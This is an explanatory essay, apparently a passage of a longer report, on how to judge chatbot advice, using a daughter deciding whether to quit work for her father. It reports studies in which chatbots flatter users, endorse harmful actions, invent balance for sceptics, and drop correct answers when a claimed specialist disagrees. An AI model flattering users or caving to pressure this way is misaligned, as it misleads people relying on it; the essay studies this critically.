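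The raters may also have responded to length and polish. In a sample of 25 posts, the top Reddit comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. In a second study, 49 raters compared versions that an AI had revised. Reddit comments that the AI revised freely averaged 317 words and ranked best overall. Those with only the changes that earlier raters had suggested averaged 120 words and ranked last.

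This shows that following the experts' suggestions was not enough to win other experts' approval. It does not prove that length was the reason, since the content changed too, and a longer reply may cover more of the problem. The ranking of the top replies also depended on the question raters were asked. When they considered long-term benefit, GPT-4o's replies with free AI revision came first.

Better qualified experts have trouble agreeing with each other. To build the filter for their trial, Luettgau and colleagues asked licensed clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors to rate, from 0 to 4, how harmful pieces of advice were. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject. The researchers then left out the least consistent raters and the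 most disputed examples, so the filter was trained mainly on the clearer cases.

If the daughter showed the chatbot's advice to one counsellor, the rating might depend a good deal on which counsellor she asked. An expert is still useful for pointing out a specific mistake, such as a suggestion that would cost her a pension entitlement, because she can check that claim in a way she can't check an overall score out of seven.

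### The same advice in a different style

People don't always prefer the chatbot's version. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 American adults advice about money problems, written in three styles. The AI style was neutral and analytical, the expert style was structured and explained general principles, and the forum style was informal and drew on personal experience. The facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning stayed the same across all three.

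Participants rated the expert style above the AI style on nine of ten questions, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The labels explained little of this difference, because the expert style still did better on eight of the ten questions when the researchers removed them. Wrong labels had more effect than correct ones, and participants rated the overall quality of AI-style advice higher when they believed it came from another source.

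This result counts against the idea that people always prefer AI advice, but the style of the advice matters. The AI style here was deliberately dry, while the chatbots in the sycophancy experiments were supportive. The study also didn't compare real financial planners with real chatbots, so it doesn't show which gives better advice.

The study does show how much ratings can change when the recommendation stays the same. Participants thought the expert-style version was less likely to cause financial harm and better suited to the person's situation, although both versions told the person to do the same thing with the same money. Some of the preference is reasonable, because participants found the expert style easier to read, and people are more likely to carry out a plan correctly if they understand it. But a reader who thinks one version is safer than another with the same content is judging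 the writing.

### When advice should challenge the user

Although people like approval, supportive advice can still be good. Suppose the daughter blames herself because her father fell while she was at work, and the chatbot tells her that nobody could have watched him all day. This answer comforts her and contradicts what she said, but it is true. Support is warranted, rather than flattery, when the facts justify it and the adviser would have withheld it if the facts had been different.

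Agreement with the user's words is a poor test of whether a chatbot is flattering her. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot that replies that she did what was right for her. The reply contradicts her statement, but it may still be what she hoped to hear.

There are several situations in which an adviser should question the user's account instead of working within it:

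- The account contains a mistaken assumption. The Decoder describes a question from someone who had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and regretted the missing bins, while the top Reddit reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.
- The plan would wrong someone. In one of the statements that Cheng and colleagues used, the writer considers claiming to have sent documents that were never sent on time.
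- Someone who is not there to reply has a stake in the decision. The daughter's account of why her brother does so little may be fair, but the chatbot has heard only from her.
- A mistake would be hard to undo. Resigning is one example. Because participants in the British trial followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice, an adviser cannot count on users to be more careful by themselves.

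In the last two cases, the chatbot can challenge the user without telling her she is wrong. It can ask what her brother would say, or whether her employer would agree to three months' leave before she gives notice. A user who has already considered these things loses only a minute by answering.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models challenged people who seemed to need challenging. They asked the models for one-word verdicts on 2,000 posts where the Reddit forum had blamed the writer. On average, the models cleared the writer 51% of the time. The forum may have been wrong in some cases, but the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgements as the standard.

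They also collected 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions. A typical model clearly took a side on only 1,432 of them. Among the replies that did, 47% endorsed the action, so a typical model openly endorsed roughly 10% of all the actions and openly objected to roughly 12%. On these figures, the most common failure is to say nothing about the problem. In the remaining replies, a model might have helped with the request or said something too vague to classify, and the researchers point out that a user can take such a reply as approval.

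When people asked for ordinary advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action in 39% of the replies that took a side. The researchers report that the models' average was 48% higher. Their charts show this as the models' rate minus the human rate, which would put the models at about 87%. Nobody knows the right rate, and some of the human advisers may have been too harsh. But if the models' rate is about 87%, their replies can't depend much on what the person did.

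The rates may be especially bad for relationship questions like the daughter's. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Anthropic's study of real conversations, in which sycophancy was most frequent in relationship advice. In these conversations, the chatbot is also usually given only one person's side.

The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Newer chatbots differ widely in how often they clear both people in a quarrel of blame, so a user's own chatbot may not have this fault to the same degree. The experiments on users all involved versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. How often chatbots flatter can change with every release, but people's liking for approval probably changes much more slowly.

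### What a satisfied user may infer

The daughter's satisfaction is good evidence that she found the answer clear and felt understood, and some evidence that she will follow it. It is very weak evidence that following it will benefit her, because people are at least as satisfied with flattery as with advice that challenges them.

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with sound advice and 88% with flattering advice. If a user starts out thinking that an answer is equally likely to be either, her satisfaction should lower her estimate of the probability that it is sound from 50% to about 48%. The numbers are invented, but the probability would stay close to 50% for any two rates this similar. Annoyance would not prove much either, since a chatbot that condemns everyone annoys people whether or not they deserve to be condemned.

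She can learn more by asking herself why she is satisfied. If the chatbot told her she might be able to take unpaid leave, or raised a question about her father's care that she had not considered, she has something to look up or discuss with her brother. If she is mainly relieved that it took her side, she knows no more about whether to resign than she did before.

Waiting to see how things turn out helps people judge advice less than they might expect. Participants who followed GPT-4o's advice felt better afterwards even when the advice was about a hobby, and people tend to credit an adviser for a good outcome that was partly luck. They also can't rely on feeling doubtful when advice is bad, because people who received unconditional approval described it as objective.

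## Whether the adviser asks about circumstances and values

However the daughter feels about a chatbot's advice, she can see whether it asked her anything first. A short argument suggests that this matters:

1. The best choice in A depends on facts and values particular to the person asking.
2. Her first message rarely contains them.
3. So an adviser who recommends an option without asking is guessing.

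The argument is mostly right about A, but both premises have exceptions, and an adviser can sometimes avoid guessing without asking.

### The same question from two people

Suppose Ruth and Helen, both 54, each send a chatbot question A, word for word, and it asks them both the same three questions.

| Question | Ruth | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| How long is your father likely to need care? | About six months, because he has advanced cancer | Perhaps ten years, because he has early dementia |
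| What would you lose by leaving? | Some savings, but as a nurse she could easily find work again | Her household's only income, in a field that rarely rehires people |
| What matters most to you here? | Being with him at the end | Keeping him safe without giving up work she loves |

Ruth should probably quit her job, after asking her employer about unpaid leave. Helen should probably keep her job and look for paid care, since she could run out of money years before her father stops needing help.

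Most of the difference comes from the facts, but values can reverse the advice even when the facts are the same. Suppose both fathers need care for two years, both women can afford two years without pay, and each has an even chance of finding similar work afterwards. Leaving could still be right for Ruth and staying right for Helen, because they care about different things. An adviser would therefore need to ask about their values as well as prognosis and money.

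### When one answer suits nearly everyone

A chatbot can answer some questions immediately, without asking about the user's circumstances or values. If the father's face has suddenly drooped on one side and his speech is slurred, his daughter should call an ambulance, whatever she values. Even in A, nearly everyone should find out about leave before resigning, because finding out takes little effort and keeps both options open.

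Conflicts between values are also less common than A might suggest. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) looked for them in 10,000 opening messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found them in 25% of the requests for personal advice. The other requests may still have depended on personal facts. In some fields, general advice is also often good enough. In *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, one in ten responses contained potentially problematic or harmful advice, often because the model didn't account for the context.

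Asking can help more when the right answer varies more between people. Suppose leaving is best for a share p of the people who send question A, but the chatbot cannot tell who they are. Without asking, its best strategy is to always recommend the more common answer. If it could identify the best choice for each person by asking perfect questions, its success rate would rise by p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. That is 50 percentage points if people divide evenly, but only 5 if staying is best for 95% of them. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the common advice would make the other 5% lose their homes, a few questions are still worthwhile.

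Some researchers now build premise 1 into safety tests. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a judge model has information about the user's circumstances that the adviser lacks, and scores how safe the advice is for that user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scores real replies against a profile drawn from the same user's earlier conversations. This is a fairer test of the chatbot, because it could plausibly have had those details without asking.

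Premise 1 also assumes that there is a best choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in some hard choices neither option is better and the two are not equally good, so a small improvement to one would not make it the better option. She thinks a machine facing such a choice should stop and wait for human input. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) doubts this as a general rule, since people have long let simpler algorithms make decisions even though those algorithms cannot recognise a hard choice. But this objection applies less to a chatbot that gives personal advice, because the user has to make the decision anyway. If Helen has answered every useful question and neither option is better, the chatbot should tell her so.

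### What the first message leaves out

Question A is ten words long and contains no answer to any of the three questions in the table, but other first messages contain more information. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. This finding supports "often" in premise 2 better than "rarely".

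People may leave out a fact because they don't know it matters. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, describes a patient who asked how to lower a laboratory value. The patient mentioned only later that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it.

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, August 2026), the most detailed study of how people word requests for advice, examined 16,447 first messages from three public collections, excluding health questions. It found that how much people disclosed about their own situation was a separate dimension from how specific their request was, although disclosure varied more between collections than most of the other dimensions. So a message can be full of personal detail and still lack what an adviser needs. The daughter might write three paragraphs about an exhausting week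 with her father and never mention his prognosis.

About 24% of the messages gave detailed requirements. Another 17% were short, vague and personal, and 11% were long but had little usable information. Baek and colleagues could not ask the users what they had left out, so the study doesn't show how many messages lacked a decisive fact. Its selection method also favoured people who stated their requests clearly, so vague messages are probably more common than these figures suggest.

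When the message is incomplete, the chatbot can give a conditional answer instead of guessing. It might tell the daughter that leaving her job is reasonable if her father has only months to live and she can return to work, but that she should look for paid care first if he may need help for years. She can then apply the advice without disclosing more. This works for a few conditions, but three yes-or-no questions produce eight cases, and she may misjudge which one she is in.

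### How medicine handles choices like this

Doctors have worked on the same problem for decades. A woman with early breast cancer can often choose between removing the whole breast and removing only the tumour, followed by radiotherapy. Survival is similar, but the treatments differ in what she goes through and whether she keeps the breast. John Wennberg, who studied why rates of surgery differ so much between similar places, called such decisions preference-sensitive. He contrasted them with effective care, where the benefits so clearly exceed the harms that nearly every eligible patient should have the treatment.

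For preference-sensitive decisions, many health systems recommend shared decision-making. The clinician, as the expert on the options, explains that there is a choice and describes the benefits and harms of each option. The patient works out which of these matter most to her, and they decide together. If one option is a mastectomy, for example, only the patient can say how much she would mind losing a breast.

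Researchers judge the quality of such a decision by whether the patient knew the important facts and whether her choice fits what she cares about. They don't count how the treatment turned out, so the measure avoids the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. The main instruments measure different parts of the process:

- The Decision Quality Instruments, which Karen Sepucha and colleagues developed for particular conditions, test a patient's knowledge, ask how much she cares about goals such as relieving pain or avoiding surgery, and compare the goals with the treatment.
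- The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, designed for screening tests, counts a choice as informed if the patient knows the relevant facts and acts in line with her own attitude to the test.
- The Decisional Conflict Scale asks whether she feels uncertain, uninformed, unsupported or unclear about her values.
- With the OPTION scale, observers rate how far a clinician involves the patient in the decision.

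The Decisional Conflict Scale measures how people feel about a decision, so a flattering adviser could improve the score by making someone feel sure. Value concordance, the match between a patient's choice and their values, is harder to fake but also harder to measure. One common method estimates which treatment patients with similar goals usually choose and checks whether this patient chose it too. If most of those patients had poor advice, this method treats their mistakes as correct choices.

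Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that describe the options and usually help people weigh them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2024), a Cochrane review, combined 209 trials with nearly 108,000 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. People who used an aid were also about 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that fit their informed values, an outcome measured in 21 of the trials. They regretted their decisions about as much as people who received usual care.

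This is good evidence that structured help with information and values can improve a decision by medicine's standard. It doesn't show that questions alone would do so, because the aids also supplied carefully checked facts about a known set of options. Nobody has compiled such facts and options for A. Still, the daughter can apply the same standard before she acts, by checking whether she knows her leave entitlement, her father's prognosis and the price of paid care, and whether her choice fits what she says matters most.

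### How often chatbots ask

In published tests, chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues removed information from 250 complete requests by real users. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". When both the goal and the details were obscured, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 10.8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6%.

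Older models asked for clarification just as rarely, even though they could often recognise an ambiguous question. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when simply given the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The recognition figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because many also called clear questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers because human raters tend to find them helpful.

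Both tests cover mostly general requests. Baek and colleagues looked at real replies to people seeking advice and found clarifying questions in 6.7% to 11.9% of them, depending on how the user wrote. Short, vague, personal messages got the most. Long messages with little usable information got no more than average once the researchers controlled for topic, length and model. Only 19% of these long messages got a direct answer. They made up 3% of messages about personal decisions, but the pattern was the same for every topic. A user who writes at length may therefore wrongly assume that the chatbot would have asked if it needed more information. The replies come from older conversations, so current chatbots may behave differently.

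### Whether asking improves the advice

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask questions more often, first with an instruction and then with training. They measured how well its final answer covered what the user wanted, using a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by omissions and unsupported assumptions.

| Version | Asks when the request is vague | Asks when it is complete | Coverage, vague request | Coverage, complete request |
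|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Instructed to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Trained to ask | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

With the instruction, the model asked questions almost as often when a request was complete as when nearly everything was missing. The trained version was much better at distinguishing the two. Its answers improved by 0.29 on vague requests and by 0.16 on complete ones. Since it rarely asked questions about complete requests, the questions may account for only part of the gain. The simulated user also answered every relevant question, and the researchers expect smaller gains with real people.

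Real people seem to like being asked about their circumstances. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed a health question of their own with two versions of a Google chatbot, one of which asked for context before settling on an answer. They rated that version more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. In interviews before the study, people valued such questions even when the answer came several turns later. But the version that asked also had a different screen layout, which may explain some of the preference. The researchers had also told participants not to act on what they learned.

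An experiment that both of these papers cite gives better evidence that missing context matters. Language models identified medical conditions in 94.9% of written cases when they had all the details. When lay people acted out the cases and described the symptoms themselves, the figure was 34.5%. Sayres and colleagues attribute the gap to users' difficulty in supplying the necessary context. Good questions might close some of the gap, but a diagnosis, unlike A, has a correct answer. For personal advice, the evidence shows that asking questions can produce answers that fit people's requests better and that people prefer, but not yet that it leads them to better decisions.

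### Fitting advice to someone's values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared ways for an adviser to use what it knows about a person's values. They used 152 real value profiles from a questionnaire that scores 19 values. Each score shows how important a value is to the person relative to her own average. For each request, their system multiplies each score by the value's relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1) and selects the two values with the highest results. Suppose the daughter scores 1.2 for caring, 0.5 for security and −0.4 for achievement, with relevances of 1, 0.5 and 1. The products are 1.2, 0.25 and −0.4, so the model would focus on caring and security.

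The values expressed in the replies matched people's profiles more closely when the model was given values selected in this way than when it was given the whole profile or the person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. This favours asking the user a few relevant questions over collecting a long file on them. But the test measured only that match, not whether those people found the advice good or benefited from it.

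Advice can also appeal to someone's values and still recommend the wrong option for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them eight dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. For each dilemma, participants read replies from three AI advisers and chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

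| Recommendation | Reasons | How often participants chose it |
|---|---|---|
| The option their measured values favoured | Their own values | 31% |
| The option their measured values favoured | The competing value | 29% |
| The other option | Their own values | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advisers to offer alternatives based on values they share. But the study used a questionnaire to determine which option a participant's values favoured, and was not designed to predict which option the participant would choose. Some participants may have already preferred the other option and so chosen the adviser that agreed with them.

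The replies show that an adviser can argue for either option from the same value. In one dilemma, caring for a friend was a reason to go to her birthday party and also a reason to stay at home and avoid becoming overextended. So if a chatbot tells the daughter that resigning honours her love for her father, she should ask it to use that same love to argue for staying. If the two arguments sound equally natural, the mention of her values has not helped her decide.

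Participants were more cautious about letting an adviser act for them than about consulting one. For new tasks, they declined all three advisers in 38% of choices about whom to let act, compared with 12% of choices about whom to consult. When choosing whom to let act, they also no longer preferred the adviser that recommended the other option.

The longest of these studies, *Tailored to you* (September 2026), found little benefit from personal information. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One version had access to their answers to a long questionnaire, another had access to their earlier conversations, and a third had no personal information. Participants noticed the personalisation but did not find the personalised versions more useful, competent or appropriate. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the five days in all three groups.

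After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too soon. This cannot explain the result for the version with memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day, and the researchers note that its different instructions may have been responsible. The AI Security Institute's trial found that people were slightly more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had their personal details, so the effect may depend on how a chatbot uses them. Neither study tested whether people make better decisions when a chatbot asks for the relevant facts.

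### Asking as a sign of good advice

If a chatbot answers A with a firm recommendation to resign without asking any questions, the daughter has good reason to disregard the recommendation, unless the chatbot already had the relevant facts from earlier conversations. The rest of the reply may still be useful. Asking questions is much weaker evidence that a recommendation deserves trust, because a single line of instructions can make a model ask them whether or not it needs the answers.

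She can test whether her answers made a difference. In a new conversation, with memory switched off, she asks A again and changes only the answer that should matter most, for example from ten years of care to six months. If the recommendation and the reasons stay the same, the question was probably for show. There may be a good reason, such as that she cannot afford even six months without pay, but the chatbot should be able to give it.

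Questions can also help a chatbot flatter her. "What is your heart telling you?" invites her to reveal the answer she wants, which the chatbot can then return as advice. Asking what she would miss most with each option is better, because her answer will show what is at stake but not which option she favours. If she has already revealed her preference, she can repeat the test with the same facts and the opposite preference. Her preference may affect the recommendation, but it should not change the chatbot's estimate of how long her father will live or how easily she could find another job.

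The conversation may also have influenced the values she stated. People often work out what they prefer only when someone asks, and the wording of the question can affect their answer. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards "personal focus", which combines openness to change with values such as achievement. If this happened to the daughter, she might give her career more weight just after the conversation than she normally would. The chatbot's recommendation would then fit the values she had just stated but not her usual ones.

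Not every such change is a distortion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can weaken users' control over their own beliefs and choices, distinguishes adopting an AI's values from clarifying one's own. It also allows for genuine moral learning, in which someone reflects on a new view and feels that it represents her. The distinction is sensible, but someone who has adopted a chatbot's values may also feel that they represent her. The daughter can protect herself by writing down what matters most to her before she opens the chat and rereading the note a few days later. If her priorities have changed, she can ask what changed them and whether she still accepts the reason.

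### Choices that change the chooser

Even with perfect questions, an adviser can learn only what the daughter values now. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the usual method of imagining the outcomes and picking the one we prefer does not work for some choices. As *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises Paul's account, an experience is epistemically transformative if the relevant knowledge is unavailable beforehand, and personally transformative if it may change what someone values. Caring for a dying parent could be both. The daughter might at first see it as an interruption to her career, but later care much less about the career.

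It is then unclear which values the advice should fit. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted combination of the values of past, present and future selves. Suppose the daughter now rates leaving 4 out of 10 and staying 6. If she leaves, she will come to rate leaving 8, and if she stays, she will still rate staying 6. If we ignore her past values and give her present values weight w and her future values weight 1 − w, leaving scores 4w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 4w, and staying scores 6. Leaving is better if w is below 0.5 and worse if it is above.

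The calculation shows exactly where the disagreement lies, but her answers to the chatbot don't determine w. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes Pettigrew's framework as progress, though it notes that Paul was not convinced. It adds that someone who sets new weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans. Ignoring future values is also risky. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI that holds people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow.

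A chatbot can still pass on what other carers have said about how caring changed them. Their accounts are evidence of what might happen to her, but they come from people whom caring has already changed, and those who regret it may be less willing to say so. A month of unpaid leave would give her some experience of caring before she has to decide whether to resign. It would not show her what the fifth year is like, and even a month might begin to change what she wants.

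## Expert consensus and expert disagreement as the standard

Unlike question A, question C has the same answer for everyone who asks it. Once someone specifies the size of the rise, the workers and the period, there is a fact about how many jobs it eliminates. A layperson cannot easily find that fact, so the obvious substitute is to ask what economists think. A tester can then grade a chatbot's answer against expert opinion instead of the truth, but the grade is only as reliable as that opinion.

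### When agreement is evidence

Expert consensus is broad agreement among the people competent on a question, and its value depends on why they agree. Goldman counts agreement as one of his five sources of evidence, but he imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Even a thousand such followers give a novice no more reason to share the guru's opinion than if he had spoken alone.

The argument uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a person would agree with a claim if it were true, divided by the probability that she would agree if it were false. A follower is certain to agree with the guru in either case, so her ratio is 1, and multiplying the odds that the claim is true by 1 leaves them unchanged.

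Suppose a layperson gives a claim about the minimum wage a 50% chance of being true. She thinks an economist would accept it 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 1.5. If one economist accepts the claim, her estimate rises to 60%. If ten economists accept it independently, the combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and her estimate rises to 98%. If nine of them are only repeating the first, her estimate stays at 60%.

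Experts' agreement can be evidence even if they aren't completely independent. Suppose a colleague always agrees with the first economist when he is right but catches one in five of his mistakes. She is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely to agree when he is right as when he is wrong, so her agreement raises the estimated probability that he is right from 60% to 65%. Economists who learned from the same textbooks can therefore still support each other's testimony, provided they would sometimes notice an error. Ten replies from one chatbot add much less, because a mistake the model learned in training is likely to be in all ten.

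A layperson rarely knows these probabilities. The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, suggests comparing possible explanations for the agreement. Researchers may agree because they know something, but also because they share a bias or are fighting a common foe. He argues that a consensus probably rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gives three conditions:

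- Social calibration: the researchers mean the same things by their terms and share standards of evidence. If one economist counts shorter hours as lost jobs and another doesn't, they may both answer "yes" to C without agreeing on anything.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way. For C, these might be comparisons between neighbouring regions, payroll records and surveys of employers.
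- Social diversity: the people who agree have different backgrounds and interests, so a single bias is unlikely to explain their agreement.

The word "apparent" in the second condition matters because a layperson can see that several kinds of studies reached similar results, but not whether they all made the same mistake.

### Reporting the split

If expert opinion is evidence, a good answer to C should say where experts agree and give the distribution of their views where they don't. Suppose someone asks 40 economists whether a particular rise would noticeably reduce the number of low-paid jobs. Eighteen say it would, 12 say it wouldn't and 10 are uncertain. A chatbot could answer "yes", which is the most common view, although most of the panel doesn't hold it. It could also just say that experts disagree, or give all three numbers.

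The table compares these answers by what a listener would probably infer about the panel. "Yes" suggests that everyone agrees, and "experts disagree" suggests an even split. The distance is the sum of the squared differences between the inferred and actual shares, so for "yes" and the first panel it is (1 − 0.45)² + (0 − 0.30)² + (0 − 0.25)². The last column repeats the calculation for a panel where 38 agree, one disagrees and one is uncertain.

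| Answer | Distance from the 18–12–10 panel | Distance from the 38–1–1 panel |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.455 | 0.004 |
| "Experts disagree" | 0.105 | 0.429 |
| The full split | 0 | 0 |

"Experts disagree" is true of both panels, but saying it about the second is false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if experts were divided. A plain "yes" about the first panel wrongly presents a divided field as united. A listener who hears only the short answer cannot tell which panel it describes.

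The probability that the claim is true depends on how the economists reached their views as well as how they split. Of the 30 with a definite view, 18 (60%) agree and 12 disagree. If all 30 reached their views independently and each has a ratio of 1.5, the six extra votes give a combined ratio of 1.5⁶, or about 11, which would raise a 50% estimate to 92%. If the 18 all rely on one study and the 12 on another equally good one, the two studies cancel out and the estimate stays at 50%. A good answer would therefore also say what each side bases its view on.

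### Economists on the minimum wage

In February 2013, the IGM Forum at the University of Chicago, which polls prominent economists at American universities, asked its panel about raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $9 an hour. Thirty-four percent agreed that this would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment, and 32% disagreed. The rest were uncertain, had no opinion or did not answer.

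The panel was less divided on the policy. Forty-seven percent agreed that the costs were small enough compared with the benefits to make the rise desirable, and 11% disagreed. So asking whether economists support a higher minimum wage would give a different impression from asking whether they think it reduces employment.

Neither result answers C as people usually ask it. The poll is more than a decade old and concerns one rise of about 24% in one country. An economist who doubts that this rise would eliminate many jobs may still expect a much larger one to. A chatbot that cites the poll should give its date and the size of the rise, because saying "economists are evenly split on the minimum wage" would go far beyond what the panel said.

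### Clinical decisions that divide doctors

Chatbots can also give much more uniform advice than the experts they imitate. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (May 2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues compared 12 language models with 25 American physicians on 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a patient in a psychiatric emergency against their will. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, each favouring some values at the expense of others. The researchers told the models to answer as an experienced physician and asked them about each dilemma ten times.

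The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, which for two options is 0 when everyone chooses the same one and 1 when the group divides evenly. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy of repeated answers to the same case was 0. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases.

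The models' answers also varied no more on cases that divided the physicians than on other cases. The correlation between variation in the models' answers and disagreement among the physicians averaged −0.005. When the researchers stopped telling the models they had to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options. The explanations were more balanced than the recommendations, and usually mentioned values on both sides before choosing one.

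Repeating a recommendation isn't necessarily a fault. An individual physician might also give the same answer ten times, and her patients would worry if she changed her mind from one day to the next. But patients of different physicians hear different opinions, while everyone who uses the same chatbot may hear the same one. Chandak and colleagues point out that the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but that a patient normally consults only one model.

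Four of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, seemed to give far less weight to the patient's autonomy than the physicians did (6% to 13%, compared with 44%). These weights depend on how the researchers labelled the options. When other physicians relabelled the options, the highest-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, although the models furthest from the physicians were mostly the same. The physicians in the comparison were a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, so their split may not match the profession's.

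These disagreements concern values as well as facts, so a split over them means something different from a split over C. Two doctors may agree on how likely a patient is to harm himself and disagree on how much risk justifies detaining him. If a patient learns that doctors are split 18 to 7 on such a case, she should conclude that her own values may reasonably decide it, rather than that the larger group is probably right.

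The experiment also does not show whether models can report expert disagreement. A model that always recommends holding the patient might still estimate accurately how many doctors would do the same. A user can ask for both the recommendation and the estimate, but should treat the estimate as a guess unless it comes from a survey.

### Scepticism about settled science

Even on questions where experts agree, a chatbot may invent a controversy to please a doubtful user. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this in July 2026 by asking three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions asked about established facts, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. The user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

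In single exchanges, none of the models shifted towards false balance overall. On climate change, Llama used about three times as much language asserting the consensus with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen also asserted the consensus more, though in a softer tone, while Mistral's assertions hardly changed. Users who expressed concern without scepticism had almost no effect on any of the models.

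There were exceptions. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical about vaccines. In climate change conversations where the user grew more sceptical over five turns, Llama rebutted myths more firmly but was less firm about basic facts. Qwen's answers weakened the most overall. The longer conversations covered only a modest number of questions, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

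The measure was mostly a count of certain kinds of wording, so a higher score means more emphatic language, which isn't always more accurate. Llama's response to sceptics is safer than giving in, but a user's doubt is not evidence about the climate, so it should make the answer neither more nor less confident. When the user is a sceptic, an answer could reasonably spend more time on the evidence while stating the same degree of certainty.

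Cheon also tested whether the models' internal activity reflected the user's scepticism. A simple classifier using this activity could perfectly separate neutral from strongly sceptical messages in Llama and Qwen, but it was only 72% accurate in Mistral. Mistral's answers may have stayed the same because it barely detected the scepticism, and they did start to change in the longer conversations. A chatbot that keeps its answer once may therefore still change it after an hour of argument.

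### When a specialist disagrees

Citing an expert is another way to put pressure on a chatbot. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured the effect on yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each accompanied by an excerpt meant to settle it. After a model answered, they asked it to reconsider. They either gave it no other opinion, told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer, or added that this assistant specialised in the field. The other assistant gave no reasons for its answer.

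The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer. The last column gives the overall change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the specialist disagreed.

| Model | No other opinion | Unnamed assistant disagrees | Specialist disagrees | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Older models, 1,989 questions* | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 10.0% | 16.9% | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% | −16.1 |
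| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.1% | 12.6% | 10.2% | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 10.1% | 15.5% | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 8.0% | 11.4% | −1.9 |
| *Newer models, up to 250 questions* | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 3.6% | 5.8% | 12.6% | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.9% | 4.0% | 7.1% | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2.5% | 3.0% | 4.4% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.4% | +0.4 |

Most of the newer models gave up fewer right answers than the older ones, but they answered fewer questions, and under different prompts, so Tang and Lin do not rank the two groups against each other. GPT-5.6-terra still lost nearly nine points, so not all newer models have overcome the problem.

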